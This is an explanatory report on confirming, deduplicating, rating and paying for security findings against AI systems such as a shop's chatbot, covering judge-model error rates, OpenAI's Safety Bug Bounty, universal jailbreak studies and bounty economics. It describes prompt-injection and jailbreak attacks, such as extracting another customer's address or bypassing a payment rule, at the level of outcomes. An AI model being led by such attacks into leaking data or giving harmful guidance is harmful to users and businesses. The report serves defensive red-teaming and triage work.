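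People checking a reported flaw in ordinary software often have hard evidence to test it against. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), researchers took 30 correct analyses of Windows crashes and altered each to blame the wrong defect or the wrong step. They gave each altered analysis to three judge models, nine times per model. One judge rejected the altered analyses every time, and the other two wrongly accepted them in four and five of their 270 queries. The judges could compare each claim with evidence from a real crash.

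A successful attack on the online shop's assistant may leave only a paragraph of text, and repeating it may produce a different one. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each. He varied the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests got a mixture of refusals, partial answers and full answers. Even at temperature zero, which should remove the randomness, 5 to 12 percent did. Larsen attributes the remaining variation to small differences in hardware calculations and inconsistent judging. The requests contained no jailbreaks and the models were far smaller than leading commercial ones, so the percentages may not apply to the shop's assistant.

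The model may also change before anyone checks the report, so an attack that fails when retested may still have worked when the hacker found it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judge models, left out commercial models partly because developers often update or withdraw them without notice.

Studies also differ on what counts as harmful. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if it gave some relevant information, even with heavy caveats and incomplete instructions. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, counted a jailbreak as successful only if the answer gave specific, actionable guidance. An incomplete answer with heavy caveats could therefore count as a success in the first study but not in the second.

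### Confirming a report

Suppose a hacker reports a message that gets the shop's assistant to reveal another customer's address. The message worked in three of five tries.

The triager first repeats the attack in a new conversation, using the same model version and settings if they are still available. The procedure in *Agentic Security* (2026) includes saving the prompt, the response, and the model's identifier and parameters for every attempt. If the original model is no longer available and the attack no longer works, the triager should mark the report as unconfirmed instead of false.

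The triager then checks the impact. Language models can make up details, so the address might not belong to anyone. The triager can look it up in the customer database and check whether the retrieval component fetched it. A safer test is to create a second customer account with an invented address and see whether the attack can extract it. If it can, this confirms a leak without exposing anyone's data.

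The triager then looks for the cause by changing one thing at a time. If the attack stops working once the search component can no longer read other customers' tickets, the flaw is in the permissions, and rewording the system prompt would not fix it.

The hacker's three successes in five tries suggest a rate of 60 percent, but they establish very little. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with a result. These are exact intervals for the same observed rate, assuming independent tries:

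| Successes | Observed rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 15% to 95% |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 36% to 81% |
| 30 of 50 | 60% | 45% to 74% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 70% |

Three successes are enough to show that the attack can work, but too few to show whether it usually works, which matters if a bounty sets a minimum success rate.

Larsen recommends one to ten samples per request, depending on the temperature. However, he wanted to identify the model's most common response, whereas an attacker may need only a rare one, so the shop should repeat its tests more times than he recommends.

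Retesting after a repair also leaves uncertainty. If the attack fails 30 times in a row, its true success rate could still be almost 10 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a test with no failures supports the claim that a harm rate has halved. A run of 520 prompts with no failures is about 14 times as probable at a rate of 0.5 percent as at 1 percent. But it is only 1.3 times as probable at 0.05 percent as at 0.1 percent, so it provides almost no evidence about whether a repair has halved the rate of a rare failure.

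An AI agent's failure to find the old flaw again is also weak evidence that the flaw was fixed. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), an agent scanned the same old version of Pillow, an image-processing library, ten times. A typical scan reported one of five known vulnerabilities, while the ten scans together reported four. The shop should replay the original attack as well as ask an agent to look for problems.

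### Deciding which reports describe the same flaw

Even software crashes with the same cause can look different. In the Windows study, seven of the ten defects tested for duplicates produced more than one crash trace, but the judge models still matched the duplicates correctly.

Jailbreaks are much harder to count. Timm and colleagues combined 67 known techniques, which allow more than 100 million variants. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Against Grok 4.5, a random sample of 1,000 variants included 63 universal jailbreaks, and a set of 500 chosen by an expert included 385. Yet both sets had their highest success rates against the same models in the same areas. The researchers concluded that the expert had exploited the same weak points more effectively rather than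 finding different ones. A client that paid for 385 separate flaws would therefore pay repeatedly for a much smaller number of weaknesses.

To check for duplicates, the shop can apply a repair and rerun all the reported attacks. Those that stop working probably share a cause, but the result depends on the repair. In the gift message example, the 19 variants that got past the first filter might have looked like 19 new findings, although one payment rule stopped them all. The shop should therefore settle duplicates after it has found a proper repair, or at least group reports by the rule the assistant broke instead of by the attack's wording.

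### Why most flags can be wrong

An automated test produces far more possible findings than a person can check. Suppose the shop's software makes 6,000 attempts and 1 percent of them succeed. The judge model catches 95 percent of the successes and wrongly flags 3 percent of the failures. These numbers are all invented.

| | Attempts | Flagged by the judge | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 60 | 57 | 3 |
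| Real failures | 5,940 | about 178 | about 5,762 |
| Total | 6,000 | about 235 | about 5,765 |

Only about 24 percent of the flags are right (57 of 235), even though the judge is right about 97 percent of the time overall. Failed attempts outnumber successful ones so heavily that a small error rate on the failed ones produces most of the flags.

The judge still saves a lot of work. At three minutes each, a person could read the 235 flagged conversations in about 12 hours, compared with 300 hours for all 6,000. But it would be a mistake to report 235 successful attacks without reading those conversations.

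A second judge can reduce the false alarms further. If it passes 90 percent of the real successes and 10 percent of the false alarms, about 51 real successes and 18 false alarms remain, so 74 percent of the remaining flags are correct. *Agentic Security* works through a similar example, also with assumed rates, in which a second judge raises the share from 14 to 57 percent. Both calculations hold only if the two judges' mistakes are independent. If both judges are the same model with differently worded prompts, they would probably misjudge the same responses.

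*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that even different models share many mistakes. It compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found accuracy only slightly better than chance in many conditions. Three of the judges were right 51 to 59 percent of the time overall, but only 17 to 30 percent of the time on responses that all the other judges got wrong. However, people labelled only responses that an earlier judge had flagged as harmful. This left out most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to classify. The results are therefore a poor guide to accuracy on a full test run, but they give good reason for caution about using a second judge to sort the responses that the first one flagged.

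Judge errors can also change which attack looks best. One method in the study makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so the judge has many chances to raise a false alarm. In one comparison, this method had the highest reported success rate but the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each test case instead of stopping at the first.

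### Measured error rates

Several 2026 studies checked judge models against human labels. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judging methods on the same answers. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each. JailbreakBench's method, which asks for a single overall verdict, did much worse. Timm and colleagues required passing scores for compliance, relevance and the share of harmful details present. *ATTCK-R* (2026) tested judges on jailbreak conversations, and *SynChain* (2026) tested one on records of AI agents' actions.

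| Judge | Human-labelled sample | Failures wrongly flagged | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADES, tested by Mu | 330 answers, with refusals excluded | 3.9% | 8% (calculated) |
| JailbreakBench's method, tested by Mu | The same 330 answers | 12% (calculated) | 25% (calculated) |
| Timm and colleagues | 600 jailbreak attempts | 2.3% | 23.6% |
| *ATTCK-R* | 300 conversations | About 12% | About 15% |
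| *SynChain* | 100 agent runs | 4 runs | None |

With the error rates Timm and colleagues measured, about 25 percent of flags in the invented 6,000-attempt test would be correct. That is close to the first calculation, but the judge would miss 14 of the 60 real successes. With *ATTCK-R*'s rates, only 7 percent of flags would be correct. The studies used different samples and definitions of success, so the table is not a ranking. The judge in *SynChain* missed no successes, perhaps because its task was easier, since it could look for evidence that an agent had carried out an action.

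Human labellers sometimes disagree too. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning complete agreement. It was 0.73 between the two human labellers in *ATTCK-R* and 0.80 in the FAR.AI study. A team that wants consistent decisions needs written examples of borderline replies for both its staff and its automated judge.

Testing software can also hide successful attacks if it records a failure whenever it cannot score an attempt. *Agentic Security* reports this behaviour in PyRIT and notes that a provider may block a response or cut it short because the attack was working. The remedy is to put these attempts in a third category, "unscoreable", and report their total separately.

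### What OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts

A confirmed finding may still fall outside the scope of the programme that received it. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, accepts some problems that are not conventional security vulnerabilities. It runs on Bugcrowd alongside the company's older security programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and OpenAI may move reports between the two.

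The main category in OpenAI's programme covers agents, AI products that act for a user. One qualifying failure is third-party prompt injection, in which an attacker's text takes over a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The attack must work at least 50 percent of the time. Another is an agent carrying out a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website at scale. OpenAI will consider other harmful actions by agents if the report shows plausible and material harm. Outside this category, the programme covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around its account restrictions.

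The 50 percent rule makes triage easier because an attack that works half the time has only a 3 percent chance of failing five times in a row, compared with 59 percent for one that works a tenth of the time. But five tries are too few to enforce the rule reliably. An attack that works 60 percent of the time would succeed fewer than three times in five about 32 percent of the time, and the triager might wrongly reject it.

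The rule also excludes attacks that could do serious damage. If an attacker plants text where 1,000 users' agents will read it, a 10 percent success rate means about 100 victims. The shop's gift message attack, which worked in three of twenty tries, would probably fail OpenAI's test even though a thief could keep placing orders until it worked. For its own programme, the shop could set a lower threshold for attacks that cost it money and ask that every report state the number of tries.

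OpenAI treats general jailbreaks as out of scope, such as getting a model to use rude language or return information that is easy to find with a search engine. It may still pay for flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This closely resembles its 2023 argument that model safety problems are not separate bugs it can fix directly.

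OpenAI instead covers certain harms through private campaigns with much narrower tasks. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), participants had to find one jailbreak prompt that would get the model to answer all five biological safety questions from a new chat without triggering moderation. Only GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop application counted. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) set ten questions for ChatGPT agent. Fixing the questions and using a single target leaves much less room to dispute what counts as success.

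Other companies publish boundaries specific to AI. Adobe has added an AI section to its bounty rules that lists the kinds of attack it most wants to see and what it excludes. The exclusions can keep a hacker from spending a week on a finding that the company would reject.

### Should bounties exclude jailbreaks?

One reason to exclude jailbreaks is that no single repair stops them all, whereas a developer can correct a missing permission check in an afternoon. Because jailbreaks have so many variants, an open offer could attract many reports of the same weakness. Many of these reports would also describe too little harm to justify a security team's time, such as a rude poem that only its requester sees. Microsoft (2024) advised customers to assume that any generative model could be jailbroken and to limit the resulting damage.

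The large differences between models in Timm and colleagues' tests weaken the claim that developers can do little about jailbreaks. In July 2026, the tests found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while random search found 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 63 for Grok 4.5. Finding one cost an estimated $278 for Gemini and $58 for Grok. The researchers argue that if outsiders can find vulnerabilities this cheaply, developers can easily patch them with defences that competitors already run. They did not test attacks that adapt to the model's replies, so Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may still have serious weaknesses.

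Exclusion can also mean that no one accepts a dangerous finding. If a hacker uses the shop's assistant to find a universal jailbreak for biological weapons questions, the shop may reject the report as the AI developer's problem. The developer may then reject it because its private campaign has closed or covers a different product.

Excluding jailbreaks that produce rude or easily available text seems reasonable. The argument for excluding universal jailbreaks in the most dangerous areas is much weaker, because OpenAI's own campaigns show that a company can define success precisely there. A developer could keep a permanent channel for those jailbreaks and merge reports of the same weakness. The shop could exclude jailbreaks that involve neither its data nor its tools, and tell hackers where to send them.

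### Rating severity

The usual scale for security flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The score depends on how an attacker reaches the system, how complex the attack is, which privileges it needs and whether another person must take part. It also depends on the damage to confidentiality, integrity (whether data and actions remain correct) and availability.

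CVSS can produce a score for prompt injection. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024), eight such attacks scored from 5.9 to 9.3. But the inputs leave a lot to judgement. The shop's gift message attack needs an ordinary customer account and no action by anyone else. Under version 3.1 of CVSS, it could get any of these scores:

| | Limited damage to integrity | Serious damage to integrity |
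|---|---|---|
| Low attack complexity | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| High attack complexity | 3.1 | 5.3 |

CVSS has no separate metric for how often an attack succeeds. If an attack works 15 percent of the time, one triager might call it complex because it usually fails, while another might call it simple because anyone can keep trying. CVSS also has no natural way to score an insulting reply.

*Human ingenuity fuels security research. AI makes it more necessary* describes two scales that Intigriti offers clients: CVSS for security findings and a custom table for safety findings, built around the product, its users and the worst outcomes. A harmful reply in a children's product would rate differently from the same reply in an internal developer tool. A custom table suits the client better, but its ratings are hard to compare with another company's. Microsoft also classifies security vulnerabilities in AI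 systems separately from harmful content.

Chains that combine both kinds of finding are the hardest to rate. Suppose a jailbreak gets the shop's assistant to write insults that only the hacker sees, and a separate flaw lets any customer publish the assistant's replies on product pages. Each might get a low rating alone, but together they let any customer publish insults under the shop's name. Intigriti advertises "clear logic for chained findings" but doesn't describe it.

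As one precedent, Microsoft rates an ordinary Windows vulnerability at a higher class if it combines with intended behaviour to produce a vulnerability of that class. This works because both classes are on one scale, whereas the shop uses two and would first have to decide how a 6 in CVSS compares with "high" in its safety table. A simpler approach is to rate the final outcome, in this case public insults in the shop's name, and use the individual steps to judge how easily an attacker could reach it.

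*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) attempts to rate severity for an AI medical assistant. It maps the steps an attacker would need and gives each the CVSS exploitability score of a similar known vulnerability. The result depends on how closely each known vulnerability matches the step, and it reflects the ease of the attack more than the harm to a patient.

A chain of flaws can also miss a reproducibility threshold that each step meets on its own. If two steps each work 70 percent of the time, independently, the whole chain works 49 percent of the time and narrowly misses a 50 percent threshold. The team would do better to test each step separately and record both flaws, because fixing one would break this chain, but an attacker could still combine the other with something new.

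## Paying for findings when automated tools also find them

A confirmed flaw in the online shop's assistant may earn the hacker who reported it thousands of euros or nothing, depending on how the shop pays for testing and whether someone else or the shop's own software found the flaw first.

### What each payment model rewards

Clients pay for testing in four main ways, and often combine them.

| Model | What earns the seller more | Who bears the cost of a search that finds nothing |
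|---|---|---|
| Bounty per valid finding | New, valid and severe flaws | The hackers |
| Prize pool | Better results than the other entrants | Mostly the hackers |
| Fixed fee or hourly rate | More days of work | The client |
| Software subscription | More customers and renewals | The client |

A bounty directs effort towards severe flaws, but it pays nothing for a thorough search that finds none. A client that wants someone to examine every part of its product therefore needs to pay for time as well.

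A prize pool lets the client set most of the cost in advance. The *Boost* page of Immunefi, a bounty platform for cryptocurrency projects, describes such an event for Firedancer, software that helps run the Solana blockchain. Firedancer's team divided the money using Immunefi's formula only after the event had ended and the last reports were settled, so entrants had to finish their work before they knew what it would earn.

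Immunefi claims that a critical bug costs an average of $6,548 to find in one of its competitions and about $66,000 in a private audit by a leading firm, according to The Block's *Crypto lost $110 million to hacks in July* (2026). Immunefi based this on 58 competitions and 1,178 audits. However, it sells the competitions, and the projects that chose them may have had buggier code, which would make each bug cheaper to find. Competitions are also cheap for the client partly because many entrants work for little or nothing.

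Bounty platforms charge for their own services too. HackerOne's AWS Marketplace listing includes a fixed subscription, which covers access to researchers and help with triage, and a separate pool of money for rewards. If rewards exceed the pool, the client pays the difference.

Bounties suit only part of a combined team's work. In the invented engagement described earlier, two hackers began by checking the software's leads and rejected one as a false alarm. This saved the shop time, but a bounty alone would have paid them nothing for it because they had no flaw to report. The shop could pay a fixed fee for checking leads and a bounty for each new flaw.

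### When someone else found the flaw first

Most bounties follow a first-finder rule, which rewards only the first person to report a valid flaw. Without this rule, the organizer might pay twenty people for the same flaw, or one hacker could share a discovery with friends so they all got paid.

Researchers usually aren't paid for flaws the client has already found, either. The Ethereum Foundation's *Program Bug Bounty* excludes bugs in an upcoming upgrade if an open issue or proposed code change already covers them. Researchers can check this before they start because Ethereum's code is public. They cannot check the shop's private test results, and the shop saves money whenever it says it already knew about a flaw.

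Immunefi addresses this problem in its rules for Firedancer's continuing bounty. To reject a report as known or duplicate, Firedancer must have specific proof that someone had already reported the issue and the team had acknowledged it. Otherwise, the hacker gets the reward.

An unread flag from an automated test would be poor proof under that rule. In the invented test of 6,000 attempts, only about 24 percent of the judge model's flags were right, so the shop doesn't know about a flaw until someone has checked the flag. The shop could confirm its own findings before the bounty opens and give the platform a dated list. A hacker who reports the gift message attack would then be paid unless the attack is on that list, even if it also appears in an unread log.

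A strict first-finder rule can also undervalue work that builds on a known flaw. In the earlier example of leaked order numbers, the software found the leak, but a person discovered that telephone staff accept the numbers as proof of identity. It would be sensible to pay that person for the difference in severity.

One automated scan can remove many potential rewards for hackers. In November 2026, a free scanning service from Anthropic sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities to curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, and rated 44 of them low severity and one medium. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that other people would probably have found and reported them separately. curl no longer pays for reports, but in a programme that does, hackers could not have claimed rewards for any of those flaws after the scan.

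### What a hacker can expect to earn

A hacker deciding whether to pursue a possible flaw can estimate the average profit:

expected return = chance the report is valid × chance a valid report is first × reward − cost of the work.

These are invented figures for one report, in euros:

| Hacker and type of flaw | Valid | First | Reward | Cost | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working by hand on a routine flaw, few automated rivals | 60% | 70% | 500 | 150 | +60 |
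| The same hacker, many automated rivals | 60% | 20% | 500 | 150 | −90 |
| Careful hacker who uses AI, routine flaw | 60% | 20% | 500 | 40 | +20 |
| Careless hacker who submits whatever an AI agent produces | 15% | 20% | 500 | 5 | +10 |
| Working by hand on a business logic flaw | 60% | 80% | 1,500 | 400 | +320 |

The posted reward for a routine flaw is 500 euros in every case, but competition from automated tools turns the first hacker's average profit of 60 euros into a loss of 90 euros. To break even, this hacker must be the first to find the flaw half the time.

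The careless hacker still makes money, because 200 reports would earn an average of 3,000 euros in rewards and cost 1,000 euros to produce. If each report takes half an hour to check, the shop spends 100 hours checking and pays rewards for only six of the reports. Raising the reward would not solve this. The manual hacker would need 1,250 euros to break even, and a reward that high would more than triple the careless hacker's profit per report.

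Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, also told Help Net Security that more competition lowers a researcher's chance of being paid, even if the advertised bounty stays the same. She expects bounties for routine medium-severity bugs to fall, while those for findings that need deeper investigation hold steady or rise. In HackerOne's 2026 survey, 68 percent of researchers said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher bounties. Sprague also points out that cheaper discovery helps attackers, so leaving medium-severity flaws unfixed may become more dangerous even as the reward for finding them falls.

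### Submissions and payouts in 2026

According to Sprague, submissions to bug bounty platforms have risen to 2.8 times their January 2025 level, and valid reports to 1.9 times. The valid share has fallen by about a third (1.9 ÷ 2.8 = 0.68). Most of the other reports are duplicates, out of scope, spam or merely informative. A growing share is still waiting for a decision or more information, so some of the fall may reflect a backlog.

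Payouts to researchers still rose 26 percent year on year in the first half of 2026, and Sprague says growth accelerated in the third quarter. Programmes are paying more for critical and novel flaws, and less or nothing for low-severity flaws and those that software can find.

HackerOne's other statements are more optimistic about quality. In an April 2026 release, HackerOne said that about 25 percent of findings were confirmed as exploitable, and that this share had "held steady" while submissions rose 76 percent in a year. In *Navigating the AI Wave*, HackerOne's November update, Lee (2026) says the ratio of useful reports to noise is improving but doesn't give the share of reports that were valid. These claims could all be true if they cover different periods or define a good report differently. Quarterly figures for the share of valid reports would make it possible to tell.

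Other platforms have also seen rapid growth. Ng's *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (2026) reports the companies' own figures for Immunefi and its competitor HackenProof. Kommersant's *Баги от ума* (2026) gives the figures for Standoff, a Russian platform run by the security company Positive Technologies.

| Platform | Period | Reports received | Reports accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne | Third quarter of 2026 | 130% more than a year earlier | Not given |
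| HackenProof | Third quarter of 2026 | About 6,100 a month, 2.4 times the December 2025 figure | Not given |
| Immunefi | January to September 2026 | 136% more than a year earlier | Not given |
| Standoff | January to September 2026 | 18,400, or 126% more than in all of 2025 | 4,700, or 48% more than a year earlier |

Standoff's figures support Sprague's account that the share of valid reports is falling. The platform accepted about 26 percent of its reports in the first nine months of 2026, compared with an estimated 39 percent or more in the same months of 2025. The 2025 estimate is a minimum because it divides the 3,200 reports accepted in those nine months by the roughly 8,100 received in the full year.

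All these figures cover software in general, and HackenProof and Immunefi specialise in cryptocurrency. Sprague says that the number of programmes with AI in scope doubled in two years and that valid AI vulnerability reports rose 222 percent. HackerOne had earlier reported 1,121 such programmes in 2025, up 270 percent in one year, which is hard to reconcile with a doubling over two years. Neither set of figures includes invalid reports about AI systems, so the shop cannot tell from them whether a bounty on its assistant would attract the same flood of invalid reports.

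It is also unclear how much of the growth comes from AI. Sprague says HackerOne cannot reliably measure this. The WordPress security company Wordfence asks researchers whether they used AI. In its *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026), the share of reports in which researchers said they had used AI rose from 16 percent in the first full week of tracking to about 66 percent. Wordfence pays the same either way, so researchers have little reason to lie. But the question covers any use of AI in the research, so the answers don't show how many reports a model wrote.

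### Automated entrants

HackerOne's 2025 figures include more than 560 valid reports from autonomous agents, which shows that agents can meet the requirements of real bounty programmes. BetaNews does not report how many invalid reports the agents sent, how severe the valid ones were or what they earned. The count also conflicts with Lee's timeline, in which Lee calls January 2026 part of a "human-only submission era". Automated reports probably became numerous in February rather than starting then.

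Some vendors advertise their agents' positions on bounty leaderboards. HACKBOX claims in a press release, *HackerOne Releases Q4 Rankings* (2026), that its automated testing product took first place in HackerOne's monthly overall rankings for the fourth quarter of 2025. According to HACKBOX, the rankings reflect researchers' ability to find vulnerabilities, the quality of their reports and their overall engagement.

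A high ranking is some evidence that clients accepted the account's reports, which a vendor cannot show by testing on its own practice systems. It does not show that the product is better than a skilled person at testing a particular system, because an agent can work on many programmes day and night and could rank highly by finding a few easy flaws in each. HACKBOX gives no figures for running costs, severity or rejected reports, and does not report how much its staff helped. A buyer could ask for these figures, and for results on AI systems if it wants those tested.

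People who direct AI tools can also find far more flaws. In *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*, Sims describes a seven-person team at the security firm Bynario that reported eight exploits to Apple in one year. The next year, the team used ChatGPT to find more than 50 in three weeks.

### Limiting who can submit

Since the third quarter of 2026, HackerOne has required researchers to verify their identity before they submit to a bug bounty. This is separate from the existing checks before payment, according to Cyber Security News' *HackerOne Requires ID Verification for Bug Bounty Program Submissions*. Researchers can still submit to vulnerability disclosure programmes without verification. The check should make it harder for banned researchers to return under a new name, but it doesn't stop a verified researcher from sending many bad reports.

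Limits based on researchers' past results deal with that problem more directly. The software project Node.js requires a minimum score on Signal, HackerOne's measure of a researcher's track record. Newcomers have no score, so Node.js tells them to contact its security team through a chat service instead, which may put off talented beginners (*New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, 2026).

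Apple limits how many reports each researcher can have open, which can hold back unusually productive hackers as well as careless ones. Anyone who reaches the limit has to wait 30 days or request a higher quota. According to Sims, the limit initially stopped Bynario from reporting five of its exploits and delayed news of one worth up to $200,000 on the black market.

Other programmes charge for each report. In October, Firedancer began requiring researchers to destroy one SOL, Solana's currency, for each report they want considered for a reward. They lose the money even if the report is a duplicate. The Ethereum Foundation also requires a small, non-refundable payment of this kind, and warns that replies may take several days because of the increase in reports.

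In the invented example, a nonrefundable charge of 20 euros per report would turn the careless hacker's profit of 10 euros per report into a loss of 10, but it would also cut the careful AI user's profit from 20 euros to zero. If the shop refunded the charge for every valid report, including duplicates, the careless hacker would lose an average of 7 euros per report and the careful one would make 12. A refundable deposit would therefore deter the careless hacker and still leave the careful one a profit, although hackers would have to trust the shop to judge validity fairly.

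Programmes can also ask for more work before submission. GitHub's *Raising the bar* urges newcomers to prepare a working proof of concept, and Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) sets higher standards for quality and novelty. These requirements add little work for hackers who already test their claims, but more for people who would otherwise submit an agent's output untested.

### Automated triage

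Platforms increasingly use AI to sort the reports that get through. Lee says HackerOne's agents now process close to half of all reports by closing clear cases, such as spam and duplicates. HackerOne reports that the agents are at least as accurate as its human analysts on these simpler decisions. If a researcher comments on an automatically closed report, a person reviews it. Ng reports that HackenProof's AI handles 70 percent of submissions without a human, and that the company aims for 85 percent by the end of 2026. Immunefi has introduced a tool that can warn researchers about a duplicate before they submit it.

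The software company Elastic built a triage agent after its bug bounty received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* (2026) reports that the agent costs about $2 per report and agrees with human decisions 85 percent of the time. At that rate, the agent and Elastic's staff would disagree on about 210 of the 1,390 reports. It matters which way they disagree, because wrongly closing a report of a serious flaw can do far more harm than passing a bad report to a person.

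These systems mainly handle reports about ordinary software. An agent checking a report about the shop's assistant would also need to repeat the attack many times before rejecting the report, which would raise the cost.

### Programmes that stopped paying

Some organisations have concluded that they cannot keep up with submissions. HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards flaws in open-source software, paused submissions in March 2026. Google stopped accepting product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty on 1 October because the vast majority of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). Google has promised an update in early 2027. Intel replaced a bounty worth up to $100,000 per flaw with an unpaid disclosure programme but gave no reason, according to Tom's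 Hardware's *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw*.

curl's experience shows what can happen after the money stops. By 2025, the share of its bounty reports that described real vulnerabilities had fallen from more than 15 percent to less than 5 percent. In January 2026, curl received seven reports within 16 hours, bringing the year's total to 20. Some of the seven identified ordinary bugs, but none described a vulnerability. The team announced that month that it would close the bounty. Stenberg's aim, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* (2026), was to remove the incentive to send badly researched reports. The bounty ended on 31 January.

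Reports fell sharply at first. But curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, and in *curl security moves again* (2026) Stenberg wondered whether the move explained part of the drop. The project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

The reports then came back. In his newsletter, *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, Stenberg describes receiving about ten a day and having thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities to deal with. Most were no longer nonsense. His slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describe a large volume of good reports, many of them duplicates because people run the same tools. Ending the bounty may have discouraged careless reports, but it did not keep the workload down, and better reports take longer to assess.

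curl changed its rules again on 26 October. Researchers must now post low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly on GitHub, while high and critical ones stay private. Stenberg hopes that outsiders will help assess the reports and check the repairs. He acknowledges in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the flaws.

Public reports would be riskier for the online shop, because anyone who read about a working refund attack could try it on the live assistant that day. The shop may also have less need for such measures. Lee says the surge has affected public programmes more than private ones, especially those with open-source code, because many researchers run the same scanners on the same files. A private bounty on the shop's assistant would avoid both problems.

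## How the partnerships are organised

When the online shop buys a combined test, it may deal with one company, two companies, or a company and several dozen freelancers. Somebody has to sign the contract, supply the testing software, choose the hackers, triage the findings and keep the results. If a tester finds at midnight that the assistant is leaking customers' addresses, the shop needs to know who will call to report it. It may also want to know whether anyone can reuse the same attack on another shop's assistant.

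Companies publish only some details of how their partnerships are organised. In the table, "not stated" means that the announcements discussed below omit the detail, although a private contract may cover it.

| Arrangement | Contract with the client | Testing software | Choice of testers | Triage | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two allied firms: Hackrate and SplxAI | Not stated | SplxAI | Not stated, presumably Hackrate | Not stated | Not stated |
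| A platform that bought a software firm: Bugcrowd and Mayhem Security | Bugcrowd, which owns both services | Mayhem | Not stated, presumably Bugcrowd | Not stated | Not stated |
| A developer that hires a platform: IBM and HackerOne | IBM is the client | Not stated | HackerOne invites them | IBM monitors reports; who checks them first is not stated | IBM uses them for training; ownership not stated |
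| A security firm with its own community: Gray Swan | Gray Swan | Gray Swan | Anyone can enter its public competitions | Automated judges, then human experts on appeal | Gray Swan reuses the techniques |
| A developer that lends its models: OpenAI and Hacktron | OpenAI is the client | OpenAI provides models | Hacktron assigns its own researchers | Not stated | Not stated |
| A funded network: Microsoft and outside researchers | Microsoft is the funder | Not stated | Microsoft | Not stated | Ownership not stated |

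### Hackrate and SplxAI

Hackrate and SplxAI remain separate firms in an alliance, so the shop could sign one contract with either firm, which would then hire the other, or sign a contract with each. A single contract gives the shop one company to hold responsible. With two, the firms could argue over whether SplxAI's software or Hackrate's hackers should have caught a missed flaw.

The alliance's only published results come from one joint project for an unnamed financial services company. SplxAI claims that its platform automated 90 percent of the manual testing tasks, covered more than 6,000 potential attack vectors, made the project four times faster and cut testing costs by 40 percent.

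The first and third of these claims are compatible only under further assumptions. Suppose a manual test takes 100 hours and every task takes equally long. If software does 90 percent of the tasks and needs no time itself, ten hours of work remain, and the test could be up to ten times faster. With a fourfold gain, the test takes 25 hours. The other 15 hours would go on overhead, such as setting up the software and checking its flags, or on remaining tasks that take longer than average. Without overhead, the tasks left to people would have to take three times as long on average as the automated ones. That is plausible, since software tends to take over quick, repetitive work first.

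The combined test took 25 percent as long as the manual one, but the client paid 60 percent as much, so each day of testing cost 2.4 times as much. Software fees may explain the higher daily cost. "Faster" could also refer to calendar time, which Hackrate could have cut by assigning more hackers without reducing anyone's hours.

Nobody outside the project can check the figures, because SplxAI doesn't describe the baseline. It might have been an earlier test of the same system, a quote for a manual test or an estimate. SplxAI also doesn't give the number of flaws, so the published claims could be true of a test that was four times faster but missed half of them.

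The figure of 6,000 attack vectors is little help, since sellers can count attacks in many ways. In November 2025, Techzine's *Zscaler protects the entire AI lifecycle after acquiring SPLX* credited the company's software with more than 5,000 attack simulations, and a product directory lists more than 25 prebuilt probes. The collection probably didn't shrink after 2024, since vectors, simulations and probes are different units, and none of these figures counts flaws.

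Zscaler has bought SplxAI, Hackrate's partner in the alliance, which had by then been renamed SPLX. Clients interested in the 2024 offer would need to ask Zscaler and Hackrate whether they still provide it together. It is more urgent for existing clients to find out whether Zscaler, a company they did not choose, now holds the records of every successful attack on their chatbots.

### Bugcrowd and Mayhem Security

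A platform can buy a testing company instead of depending on one as a partner, as Bugcrowd did when it acquired Mayhem Security in November 2025 on undisclosed terms. Mayhem was founded out of Carnegie Mellon University in 2012 as ForAllSecure. In 2016 it won the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for automated hacking systems run by the US defence research agency DARPA. According to Computer Weekly's *Bugcrowd brings Mayhem AI to bear on ethical hacking community*, Mayhem's platform tests code, lists of software components and APIs. Mayhem also provides environments in which AI developers train agents to run, break and test software.

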